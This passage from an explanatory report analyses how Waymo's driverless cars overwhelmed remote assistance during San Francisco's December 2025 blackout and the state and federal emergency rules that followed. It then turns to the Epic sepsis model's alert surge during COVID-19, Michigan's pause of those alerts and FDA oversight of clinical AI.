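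A modest increase in the time per request is enough to cause this. Waiting cars then block junctions, which slows traffic further and makes later requests take longer, so the queue grows faster. Even if demand fell to eight requests a minute, the assistants would reduce the queue by only two a minute and would need another hour to clear it. This slow recovery may partly explain why the city's reports peaked after Waymo suspended its service, although unfinished trips probably contributed too.

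Small outages would have given little warning that a safeguard dependent on a fixed number of assistants could become inadequate as the fleet grew. Suppose that each car in a dark area asks for help once every ten minutes and each request takes an assistant five minutes. Then 20 cars keep ten assistants busy, and 100 cars keep 50 busy. A team of 70 can answer promptly in both cases, but it reaches its limit at 140 cars, and 200 cars would require 100 assistants. A company that had been through several outages with 20 to 100 cars could reasonably have concluded that its safeguard worked, and it would have been right for outages of that size.

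The order in which assistants take requests may also matter. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in images of the blackout that some Waymo cars were blocking others. Helping the car that has waited longest may then achieve nothing, because the car in front has to move first. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith offered this only as speculation, along with the possibility that the cars had lost their wireless connection. Other specialists also suspected the phone network in the first days. Waymo's later account points to overload instead, but the city has not seen the data that would confirm it.

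According to SFCTA, Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests had delayed both help for its cars and its answers to first responders who called the hotline to report them.

### Bad management or a missing requirement

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and in Koopman's view it should have suspended its service as soon as they began to have trouble. The timeline supports this view, since Waymo knew about dark signals five hours before the surge and was already calling some cars back by 3 pm. If it had withdrawn them all then, the ambulance would probably have got through. PG&E's overly optimistic estimates of when power would return did give Waymo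 one excuse for waiting.

Smith puts more weight on what the cars must do while they wait. SAE International's standard J3016 sorts automated driving into levels. A level 4 system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without relying on a human. This condition is a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. Smith has argued for four years that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. Smith thinks a car that pauses in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver would not arguably belongs at level 3, where a person must be ready to take over.

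By this reading, the cars did what Waymo had designed them to do. Its filing says they "wait until their requests are addressed" and mentions no time limit after which a car stops waiting and moves out of the way.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who defended Waymo's performance, also thought the confirmation rule had caused the jams. Riggs would let the cars cross without asking, while Smith would also accept a car that moved out of the traffic and stopped.

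Both readings are partly right, but the missing requirement seems the more serious problem. The trouble that evening built up over hours, so better management could have prevented most of it. Better management would help much less in a disaster that stopped hundreds of cars within a minute.

The scale of the problem was new, but people had described each part of it in advance. Waymo called the blackout "a novel challenge", but Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal road-safety agency, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that "California loses power all the time". Smith and Matthew Wansley, another law professor, had already called for emergency planning that allowed for overwhelmed remote assistants, lost communications and roads blocked by driverless cars. In late 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended "break-the-glass plans"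 for emergencies. Waymo's hotline had also failed before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

### What emergency managers asked for and what Waymo changed

On 2 March 2026, a committee of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, held a hearing on the blackout. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the Department of Emergency Management, complained that first responders had become "default roadside assistance" for Waymo. Pat Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, said that crews could not always reach the company by phone. Even when crews did get through, Waymo's remote staff sometimes could not move the car, so a firefighter had to do it.

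Both departments asked Waymo to connect the city's "avoid the area" messages directly to its software, so that its cars would stay out of emergency scenes. Cooper would not commit to this at the hearing, although a state law was due to impose related duties from July. Waymo also declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many extra staff it had hired for surges.

Waymo had made other changes by then. An internal alert now notifies staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can act sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out and send that information to its cars. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, told the hearing that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo said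 it had given hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Cooper also promised a line of communication that would stay open during large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Cutting the number of requests is a sensible way to fix an overloaded queue. In the invented example, halving requests to six a minute would occupy only 42 assistants, even if each request took seven minutes. Waymo would otherwise need 14 more assistants, and more again whenever the fleet grew. But a car that doesn't send a request gets no second opinion at a junction full of pedestrians and confused drivers, so a fair test of the change would have to count collisions as well as stalled cars.

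The city has had uneven influence on these changes. Two days after the blackout, Lurie publicly demanded a direct line of communication during emergencies, and Waymo later said it had provided one. The emergency managers left the hearing with an offer of further talks on their most precise request. SFCTA planned to use a federal grant to develop joint emergency protocols, and supervisors asked Waymo to take part.

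### Fireworks and floods

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks. Afterwards, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Many people there lost phone service. Koopman pointed out that a car without communications cannot get help, and that a few dozen assistants cannot free 100 cars at once.

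Lurie wrote to California's transportation secretary that the controls first responders use to move a car had reportedly not "work[ed] as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Waymo blamed extreme congestion, with some justification, since the bridge was closed and human drivers were also stuck for hours. Waymo also listed large events that its cars had handled successfully, including the Super Bowl and World Cup games, according to Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026). Still, the jam showed that many cars could need rescuing at once for reasons that information about blackouts would not address.

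Some residents wanted the cars kept away from large events. Smith agreed that this might work as a short-term measure in some situations, but objected that people such as emergency-room staff still have to get to work. The same objection applies to suspending the service early in a blackout, and it will grow stronger as more people depend on driverless taxis.

Waymo did somewhat better in the storm of 18 November 2026. It tracked the storm for hours, reduced its operations in advance and paused service across the Bay Area shortly after 11 am, while staying in contact with emergency managers (Focal News, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets*, 2026). Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction at Oak and Cole Streets and another broke down on Bayshore Boulevard (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026).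 Campbell reported that several cars had caused traffic jams (*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

Waymo withdrew its cars sooner than in December and kept in closer touch with the city. This is modest evidence of better management, though a storm with hours of warning is easier to handle than a sudden power failure. Neither the fireworks nor the flood is known to have knocked out traffic signals across a large part of the city, so they provide little evidence about Waymo's change to how its cars handle junctions where the signals are out.

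### The earthquake question

Emergency planners worry most about a similar disruption after an earthquake. In its filing, SFMTA recalls the fires that followed the 1906 earthquake and warns that gas leaks and wrecked roads could again hamper fire engines and evacuations. It wants companies to have plans for moving their cars out of the way quickly.

Several of Waymo's changes could fail in those conditions. Cars may be unable to receive the blackout information if the phone network is down. Waymo's facilities could lose power, as they did in December. Rubble, closed streets and crowds would also prompt requests unrelated to traffic signals. In the invented example, suppose the new software removes six of the 12 requests a minute, but the earthquake adds ten of other kinds. At seven minutes each, the resulting 16 requests a minute would need 112 assistants.

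Soon after the blackout, Koopman suggested that Waymo hold disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials. Koopman also said in *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025) that regulators would be derelict if they did not now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. In February, SFMTA asked the state to require companies to join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a disaster, and on-road exercises where a city requested them.

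In July 2026, Lurie was still asking the state to make companies demonstrate their readiness "through testing and exercises", according to EVwire. By early December, no one had publicly reported testing Waymo's changes against an earthquake.

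## How emergency services' complaints became rules for driverless cars

San Francisco was complaining about stalled driverless cars long before the blackout. In January 2023, the county transportation authority asked the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses companies to carry paying passengers, to reject Waymo's request to run a commercial service throughout the city. In its objection, quoted in a June 2026 background paper by the California State Assembly, the authority wrote that people had been calling 911 about driverless cars that drove erratically or blocked traffic for minutes or hours. The authority thought these calls covered only a fraction of the stops, because most stops happened late at night, when few people were around to notice, and many people would not think of calling 911 about a stationary car.

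The calls clustered on downtown streets, bus and cycle routes, and the 12% of streets where more than 68% of severe and fatal crashes happen. The cars may have done most of their driving there, so the calls were weak evidence of how often the cars stalled but better evidence of the kind of failure to expect.

The commission let the services expand anyway. In August 2023 it approved round-the-clock commercial rides by Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders, stalled at junctions and been in a collision with a fire engine. The DMV could suspend or revoke a company's permit but had no milder sanction, so it asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit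 after claims that the company had concealed the dragging by pausing a video of the crash. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver.

The Assembly's paper points out that the DMV's new powers to restrict a fleet resemble the terms of its deal with Cruise. In this case, the department probably learned more from its own lack of options than from anyone's advice.

### A San Francisco bill

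The emergency services had more direct influence on AB 1777, the 2024 law that set the 30-second and two-minute limits. Assemblymember Phil Ting, who represented San Francisco, wrote the bill. *Ting's Legislation to Improve Public Safety When Autonomous Vehicles Operate* (2024), published by his office, called it a direct response to the city's experience, including cars that had hampered firefighters at several scenes and driven into crime scenes. Darius Luttropp, then the fire department's deputy chief of operations, thanked Ting for "critical first steps" and expected more work to follow.

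The governor signed California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) on 27 September 2024, but the bill delayed its main duties until 1 July 2026. The blackout happened during those 21 months, so the 30-second limit was law but did not yet apply to Waymo when a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to the company that evening.

Meanwhile, the DMV was writing detailed rules. It published a first draft on 30 August 2024, held a workshop that October, formally proposed the rules in April 2025 and held a public hearing in San Francisco on 10 June. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* lists vehicle and technology manufacturers, privacy and consumer advocates, and local transport agencies among the attendees. It does not mention fire or police departments, although the city's transport agency passed on some of their views in its letters.

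The DMV took comments on a revised text from 3 to 18 December 2025, and the power failed two days after comments closed. The DMV opened a second revision for comment in January and adopted the rules on 28 April 2026. AB 1777 had set the main limits long before then.

Companies won several changes, some of them sensible. The old rules required companies testing their cars to report every "disengagement", meaning each time someone or something switched off the automated driving. This included routine and precautionary takeovers, so a cautious test driver could make a system look bad. Companies now report takeovers only when a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably.

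Another change made the DMV's review less demanding. To get a permit, a company has to describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system poses no unreasonable risk. According to the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the description must cover how the company tests its plans for responding to incidents, for example through simulations, dry runs or tabletop exercises. It must also give the average and maximum delays on the link between a car and its remote assistant. After comments, the DMV decided that companies need only explain how their evidence supports the argument and need not submit all of it, so an official can learn that a company holds drills without seeing the results.

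### The duties as engineering requirements

A company must keep a free telephone line open to emergency officials whenever its cars are on public roads. The person who answers must know the situation of all the company's cars and be able to control them. An ordinary call centre would fail this requirement even if it answered instantly. The company needs a live view of its fleet, controls that reach each car, and enough people to staff the line.

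The number of people depends on how many calls arrive at once. Because calls come at irregular times, some callers have to wait even when there are enough operators on average. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory (random arrivals and call lengths that vary widely), the share of callers who wait longer than time t is:

share waiting longer than t = C × e^(−(s − a)t/h)

Here s is the number of operators, a is the average number the calls keep busy, h is the average length of a call, and C is the chance that every operator is busy when a call arrives. Suppose a company gets 12 emergency calls an hour, each lasting five minutes, which is enough to keep one operator busy. About 30% of callers will wait longer than 30 seconds if two operators are on duty, and about 1.5% will if there are four. If a disaster quadruples the calls, four operators can't keep up, and the company needs nine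 to get back to 1.5%.

AB 1777 requires the company to staff the line so that calls are answered within 30 seconds, but it doesn't specify what share of calls may be answered late or what call volume the line must withstand. No finite staff could guarantee that every call is answered in time, while under a looser reading a company could certify compliance after handling only a normal month's calls. An engineer would want something like "95% of calls within 30 seconds, at ten times the usual volume", which an outsider could test by having many people call at once.

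Each car must also carry a two-way voice device, so that a firefighter standing beside it can reach a remote operator within 30 seconds without going through a dispatcher. This partly makes up for the external indicator that San Francisco wanted and did not get, since crews can ask whether the car will stay put, although they have to walk up to it first. AB 1777 exempts heavy goods vehicles from this requirement and lets the DMV write separate rules for them.

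**Closed areas.** An official can tell a company to keep its cars out of an area by sending an emergency geofencing message (a geofence is a boundary on a digital map). The official can identify the area by a street address or junction and needs no special software, but must say how long the closure will last. The company then has two minutes to turn the message into an instruction to its fleet. When an official asks to use the system, the company has 30 business days to provide everything needed, so a fire department that first asks during a disaster may not get access in time.

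Commenters complained that the California DMV's draft went beyond AB 1777, and the department agreed. It rewrote the definition so that the company's duty is to issue the instruction. But its public announcement said that cars already inside the area must leave, that no others may enter, and that violations could lead to permit restrictions or suspension. A fire officer cares whether the cars actually leave and stay out. The companies also have a point, because a car stuck in gridlock cannot leave in two minutes, whatever its instructions. A limit on how long cars may remain, with an exception for blocked roads, would have addressed both concerns.

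A company must now file an immobilisation report when its driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, at the scene or remotely. The company must state how long the car was stopped, what was done to move it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks. The company must also state whether several of its cars were immobilised at the same time.

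That last item is a small advance because it can reveal correlated failures. But the definition excludes any car that drives off by itself after a remote assistant has helped it. An evening like the blackout might therefore produce only about 60 reports from nearly 1,600 stops. The DMV would know about the cars that needed towing, but very little about the queue for remote help that had stopped most of the others.

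Since 2018, companies have had to give the police a plan for dealing with their cars. The new plans must explain how to approach a car safely, tell whether it is driving itself, disconnect its power and remove it from the road. Companies must update them every year. If a car has an override system that lets someone on board move it, the company must give police and firefighters access to the system and train them to use it. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) also lists a general duty to support first-responder training.

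Training can save minutes when crews need to get passengers out after a crash. Emergency managers find it less attractive as a remedy for stalled cars, because it prepares firefighters to do a job that the managers want the companies to do. Crews also have to remember different instructions for each company's vehicles.

### "Edge cases" and the federal regulator

On 8 July 2026, a week after California's duties took effect, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, wrote to all developers of driverless systems. It had found a "clear pattern" of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that such scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the failure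 to handle them a "functional insufficiency", the engineering term for a system's inability to handle the conditions it meets even though nothing in it has broken.

Morrison's objection to "edge case" is sound for a large fleet. If each car came across an active emergency scene once every 100 days, a single driver might reasonably call that unusual, but a fleet of 3,000 cars would meet 30 such scenes a day. Its developer could collect plenty of real examples and would have little excuse for treating them as edge cases. The argument is harder to extend to an earthquake or a blackout across a third of a city, which are rare even for a fleet. A company could fix everything in Morrison's letter and still be unprepared for them.

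The letter told developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately and to present their solutions at meetings to be held by the end of July. It threatened enforcement against companies that left significant safety problems unsolved, but set no minimum standard for the solutions. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency had begun developing performance standards for driverless cars and drafting its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017.

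### Texas and Congress

EMS1 reported in *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (June 2026) that Texas was also tightening its rules after driverless taxis had blocked first responders. The new regulations would require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. Requiring a plan at least makes a company think about emergencies before it starts a service. How much the plan protects anyone depends on what it has to contain and whether someone tests it.

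On 28 July, Representative Kevin Mullin, whose district is just south of San Francisco, announced a federal bill alongside the city's mayor, fire chief and police chief, according to his office's *Rep. Mullin Introduces Bill to Standardize Autonomous Vehicles Protocol During Emergencies* (2026). His office's *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* also cites incidents outside California, in Austin, Phoenix, Las Vegas and Dallas. PolicyRisk's *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* lists the bill, H.R. 10033, as introduced, the first step in Congress.

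The U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (2026), borrows California's two numbers but makes the second much stricter. A company could not operate a driverless car unless it complied with a closure within two minutes, although a car could keep driving to leave the closed area. The two minutes would start when the official sent the notice, not when the company received it.

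It would also require every company to publish a guide explaining how emergency crews can work with the company during floods, earthquakes, wildfires, severe storms, extreme heat, evacuations and major infrastructure failures. The Secretary of Transportation would have two years to write a minimum standard for this cooperation and would have to consult state and local emergency management agencies. Companies would submit the guides in a uniform format, along with short "rescue sheets" for use at the scene, which would help crews who deal with several makes of car.

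The bill would give domain experts a formal role in writing the standard, whereas AB 1777 relied on a sympathetic legislator. The standard would cover how crews communicate with companies, move cars and reach passengers, but it would not require a company to show that its cars can drive through a district without working signals.

### California's second law

AB 1777 did not address one of San Francisco's main complaints, the long wait for company staff to come and move a stuck car. Writing for the League of California Cities, Conklin (2026) argued in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that existing law did not require companies to send help to the scene, so local crews could be left to deal with the problem. Senator Dave Cortese's bill, SB 1246, took up this issue.

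The time limit in the bill weakened with almost every revision. *No Driver, No Oversight?*, from Senator Cortese's office, promised first responders a contact at the scene within 10 minutes. Amendments summarised by the California Legislature in May 2026 changed this to 20 minutes, at least 90% of the time. The new limit was looser but better written, because it specified how often a company could miss it. The June version, described in the Assembly Transportation Committee's *SB 1246* (2026), left the DMV to set maximum times by regulation. By July, according to a California State Assembly analysis, the DMV only had to adopt guidelines on "reasonable" times.

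Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, from a libertarian think tank, objected that the bill's original 10-minute limit ignored geography and traffic. It also opposed requiring one remote worker for every three cars, because the bill did not link this ratio to how often cars need help. Both criticisms are reasonable. A fixed ratio would force a company whose cars rarely need help to hire workers it doesn't need, and might still provide too few in a blackout. The legislature later dropped the ratio. The motives behind the bill were also mixed, since a California Legislature analysis names a trade union, SEIU, as its source, and a staffing ratio creates jobs.

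The governor signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028 (CalMatters, *SB 1246*, 2026). Companies will have to send a technician immediately when an official asks for one or when a car is stuck and obstructing traffic. A city or county can sue for up to $5,000 for each failure to do so, and for up to $10,000 for each commercial driverless car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician (enacted text in GovBuddy, *SB 1246*, 2026). The city or county that sues keeps the money.

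| | AB 1777, in force since July 2026 | SB 1246, from July 2028 | Federal bill, introduced July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | Answer within 30 seconds | Keeps this limit | Answer within 30 seconds |
| Closed areas | Instruct the fleet within two minutes | Also acknowledge the message within two minutes | Comply within two minutes |
| Staff at the scene | No duty | Send a technician immediately | No duty |
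| Fines | None specified | Up to $5,000 or $10,000, for failures at the scene | Civil penalties under federal vehicle-safety law |

SB 1246 also addresses correlated failure, defining a fleetwide failure as one in which shared software, communications, navigation or operations immobilise a substantial number of a company's cars in one area, or are likely to. The company must then immediately tell local authorities, including emergency dispatchers, the location and condition of the affected cars. During the blackout, dispatchers had to find this out one call at a time.

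Companies must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote-assistance sessions they predict in their own planning, and enough staff to respond immediately. This is close to the requirement that was missing in December 2025, but regulators will struggle to check a company's prediction without knowing how often its cars request help. US Senator Markey asked seven companies for that information, and they refused to provide it (Markey, 2026). The quarterly records that SB 1246 requires cover technicians' response times, immobilisations and fleetwide failures, but not routine requests for remote help.

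The staffing duty has an exception for cars that lose their mobile connection through a wider network failure outside the company's control. It would be unfair to blame a company for a collapsed phone mast, but the exception means the duty may lapse after an earthquake, when it would matter most. Companies would still have to send technicians, though traffic after the earthquake could delay them.

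### Weak penalties and late rules

Police can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The officer leaves it in the car with the registration papers, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer considered the driving dangerous. The Assembly's paper found that no penalty was specified and that it was unclear what the DMV would do with a notice. The police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department relies on each company to report its own offences.

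SB 1246 addresses this criticism only in part. Its fines cover failures at the scene but not slow answers on the phone. The 30 minutes start when an official requests a technician, usually by calling the company. A dispatcher who is still on hold has presumably not requested anything yet, so a company could delay the start of its own penalty period by answering late. The DMV could still restrict the company's permit for breaking the 30-second rule, but only if it found out and chose to act.

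The fines are also small for a large company. If 60 cars each obstructed an emergency operation for long enough, the fines would total at most $600,000. Permit restrictions are a more serious threat, since they stop cars from earning money. In July 2026, before SB 1246 passed, a San Francisco supervisor was seeking city fines (ABC7 News, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026).

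The rules also came long after the harm. Nearly three and a half years passed between San Francisco's objection and the first enforceable time limit for answering calls, and the duty to send technicians will take effect two years after that. Faster rulemaking would probably have helped in the blackout, because dispatchers would have been legally entitled to a quick answer and the fire department could have ordered cars away from whole streets. However, a car waiting at a junction for a remote assistant may be unable to obey an order to leave.

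There is little evidence yet on how well the duties work. Three days after they took effect, the controls for first responders reportedly failed in the Fourth of July traffic jam. One night is too little to judge a law by, but it shows that a certificate of compliance does not guarantee working controls.

### What the crash record can answer

According to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Waymo said it was still reviewing the April rules, while Aurora, which makes self-driving lorries, welcomed a path to carrying freight in California.

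The industry has a better defence in the crash figures. Companies reported 218 crashes with injuries and two deaths nationwide between 2021 and mid-2026, according to the Assembly's paper. Of the injury crashes, 183 were minor and seven were serious. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025. Human-driven traffic kills around 40,000 Americans a year. These figures cover different periods and places, so they can't be combined into a meaningful crash rate. But they suggest serious crashes are uncommon, which strengthens the case for allowing the cars on the road.

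But these figures cover only crashes, so they would not include the death of a patient whose ambulance arrived 40 minutes late because of a stalled car. The crash record is therefore a good argument against banning the cars, though it does little to answer the fire department's complaint about this other kind of harm.

Nearly all of California's new emergency duties begin only after something has gone wrong and an official has made a phone call. None of them makes a car better at recognising a flare or a fire hose. Communication duties are easier to write because anyone can time a call, whatever software the car uses. States also have firmer legal ground for regulating operations on their roads than for regulating the vehicles themselves, because federal vehicle rules override California's where the two conflict.

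That leaves driving skill largely to NHTSA. The agency says federal law allows only strictly objective performance standards, so it will have to turn "get out of the way" into a test that gives the same result whoever runs it. An emergency scene with smoke, hoses and an officer waving in the road is difficult to standardise, and a dark city full of waiting cars would be harder.

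## Hospital prediction models in the COVID-19 pandemic

When a driverless car blocked a San Francisco fire crew, the firefighters had to call the company and wait. Nurses who notice that a hospital's AI system is malfunctioning are better placed, because they often work for the organisation that can turn it off. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off the alerts from a model that warns of sepsis, which is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's reaction to an infection.

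### How a sepsis alert works

A sepsis model repeatedly calculates each patient's risk score from vital signs, such as temperature, heart rate and breathing rate, and from laboratory results and other records. The software alerts staff when the score reaches a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more sepsis but causes more false alarms. According to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Michigan used a cut-off of 6 for the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the patient-records company Epic Systems, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6.

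Because few patients have sepsis, false alarms can outnumber correct alerts even in normal times. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested a sepsis model on almost 32,000 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. For every 1,000 stays, the model flagged about 20 of the 33 with sepsis (62%) and about 120 of the 967 without it (12.4%). It therefore gave about six false alerts for every correct one and missed about 13 cases of sepsis.

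Suppose an epidemic adds 200 patients with a new viral pneumonia. They have fevers and breathe fast, as patients with bacterial sepsis often do, and half of them trigger an alert. The model now produces about 220 false alerts and the same 20 correct ones, or 11 false alerts for every correct one. It still catches 62% of the original sepsis cases, but a fever is now much weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis.

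This is an example of dataset shift, in which a model performs worse because the data it is used on differ from the data it was developed on. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) cites the Michigan model as an extreme case and says that the pandemic "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis".

An epidemic can also change what doctors do. The supplement to Finlayson and colleagues' letter describes an earlier study of hospital records. For up to 86% of laboratory tests in that study, the timing of the order mattered more in a prediction model than the result did. If doctors start ordering a standard set of tests for everyone with a cough, risk scores may rise even for patients who are no sicker than before.

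### Alerts in 24 hospitals

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the Epic model's alerts in four health systems, based in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, from November 2019 to April 2020. They aligned the hospitals' records by the week of the first COVID-19 case, used a cut-off of 6 throughout, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

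| Weeks from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% while daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert generally rose in the larger hospitals but varied more in the smaller ones.

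Part of the increase in the share of patients triggering alerts occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. Patients who come in for these are usually fairly healthy and seldom trigger alerts. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered one, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients, well short of 21%. Cancelled operations cannot account for the other 410 alerts a day.

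It is less clear how many of the extra alerts were wrong, because Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They note that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave were transferred to intensive care or died, so many alerts may have been for patients in real danger. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious, but the evidence better supports Wong and colleagues' more cautious claim that dataset shift could have caused the increase. Even a correct alert could have been unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

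The model also performed poorly before the pandemic. Michigan researchers tested it on almost 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and rarely found any that staff had not already flagged, according to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* reports that this was substantially worse than the developer had claimed. A local test on ordinary patients could have revealed much of this without anyone anticipating a pandemic.

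### Who switched it off

Michigan's nurses reported that the model was producing too many alerts. A committee chaired by Singh, which governed the hospital's use of clinical AI, decided to pause them. Wong and colleagues date the pause to between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Raising the cut-off would also have reduced the number of alerts, but the model would have missed even more sepsis.

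The decisive requirement was an organisation where nurses had somewhere to report the problem and someone who understood the model had the authority to stop it. Michigan met this requirement and stopped the alerts within weeks, largely because it did not need Epic's agreement.

The clinicians' influence is easy to trace, but it was local. Neither study reports that Epic changed its software in response, or what the other three health systems did about their alerts. Neither measured what happened to Michigan's patients after the pause. If the model rarely found cases that staff had missed, switching it off probably did little harm, but this inference rests on pre-pandemic data.

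Simply monitoring the share of patients with an alert might have prompted a review sooner. Across the 24 hospitals, that share stayed between 8.5% and 9.6% in the nine weeks up to and including the week of the first case, then rose to 10.6% the next week. The number of alerts did not look unusual until the week after that. The early rise in the share came entirely from the fall in patient numbers, so it was a sign that the patients had changed but did not prove that the model was wrong. One hospital's figures would also fluctuate more than the combined ones. Still, the rise would have given a committee reason to look at the model at least a week before Michigan paused it.

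Finlayson and colleagues turned this experience into a checklist. For new diseases and other "black swan" events, they advise committees to monitor the model's performance and give clinicians an easy way to report problems. Clinicians should flag any model that a recent event may have affected. Depending on the cause, the remedy may be to deactivate the model temporarily or retrain it.

Hospitals are still working out who should make that decision. Marcus Schabacker, who runs the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, told a conference in November 2026 that health systems should answer "Who has the authority?" before they introduce a tool. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), someone has to be able to override the system immediately, suspend it across a unit, and decide when it is safe to use again. Hospitals can test the arrangement with drills.

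### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Its main guidance on changing AI models after approval, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), covers a plan that a manufacturer submits with its application to sell a device. Under this guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

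The plan should also list anything that will trigger retraining, such as drift in the data. If a retrained model fails its preset test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should not implement the change. This is a useful safeguard against a rushed fix in an emergency. The FDA issued the current version of the guidance in August 2025, and its recommendations are not legally binding.

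A manufacturer could name an epidemic as a trigger for retraining. But the guidance's core advice on testing is to use data that represent the intended patients. A manufacturer could collect such data in ordinary years, and the advice includes no separate pass mark for an epidemic.

Retraining would probably have come too late in spring 2020 anyway. The sepsis evaluation described above found 1,049 cases of sepsis in almost 32,000 hospital stays, and no hospital would see that many patients in the first weeks of a pandemic. Some hospital software also falls outside these rules because US law excludes certain software functions from its definition of a medical device.

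In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on monitoring devices in use, the FDA acknowledged that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. It asked what should trigger a closer evaluation and how organisations respond when performance deteriorates. It listed changes in clinical practice, patient demographics and healthcare infrastructure among the causes of drift, but did not mention epidemics. Comments closed on 1 December 2025, and the FDA stressed that the document was not guidance.

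The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices, which covers them from design to maintenance, had been a draft since January 2025 and was on the lower-priority "B-list" in the agency's plans for fiscal 2026. In October 2026, the agency made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In August, the FDA (2026) had also issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which included monitoring after release.

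How often anyone checks a model matters as much as whether they check it. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010, on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and gave seven more false alarms among the 89 without it. A yearly check could catch a decline that slow, but in 2020 the share of patients with an alert more than doubled in about three weeks.

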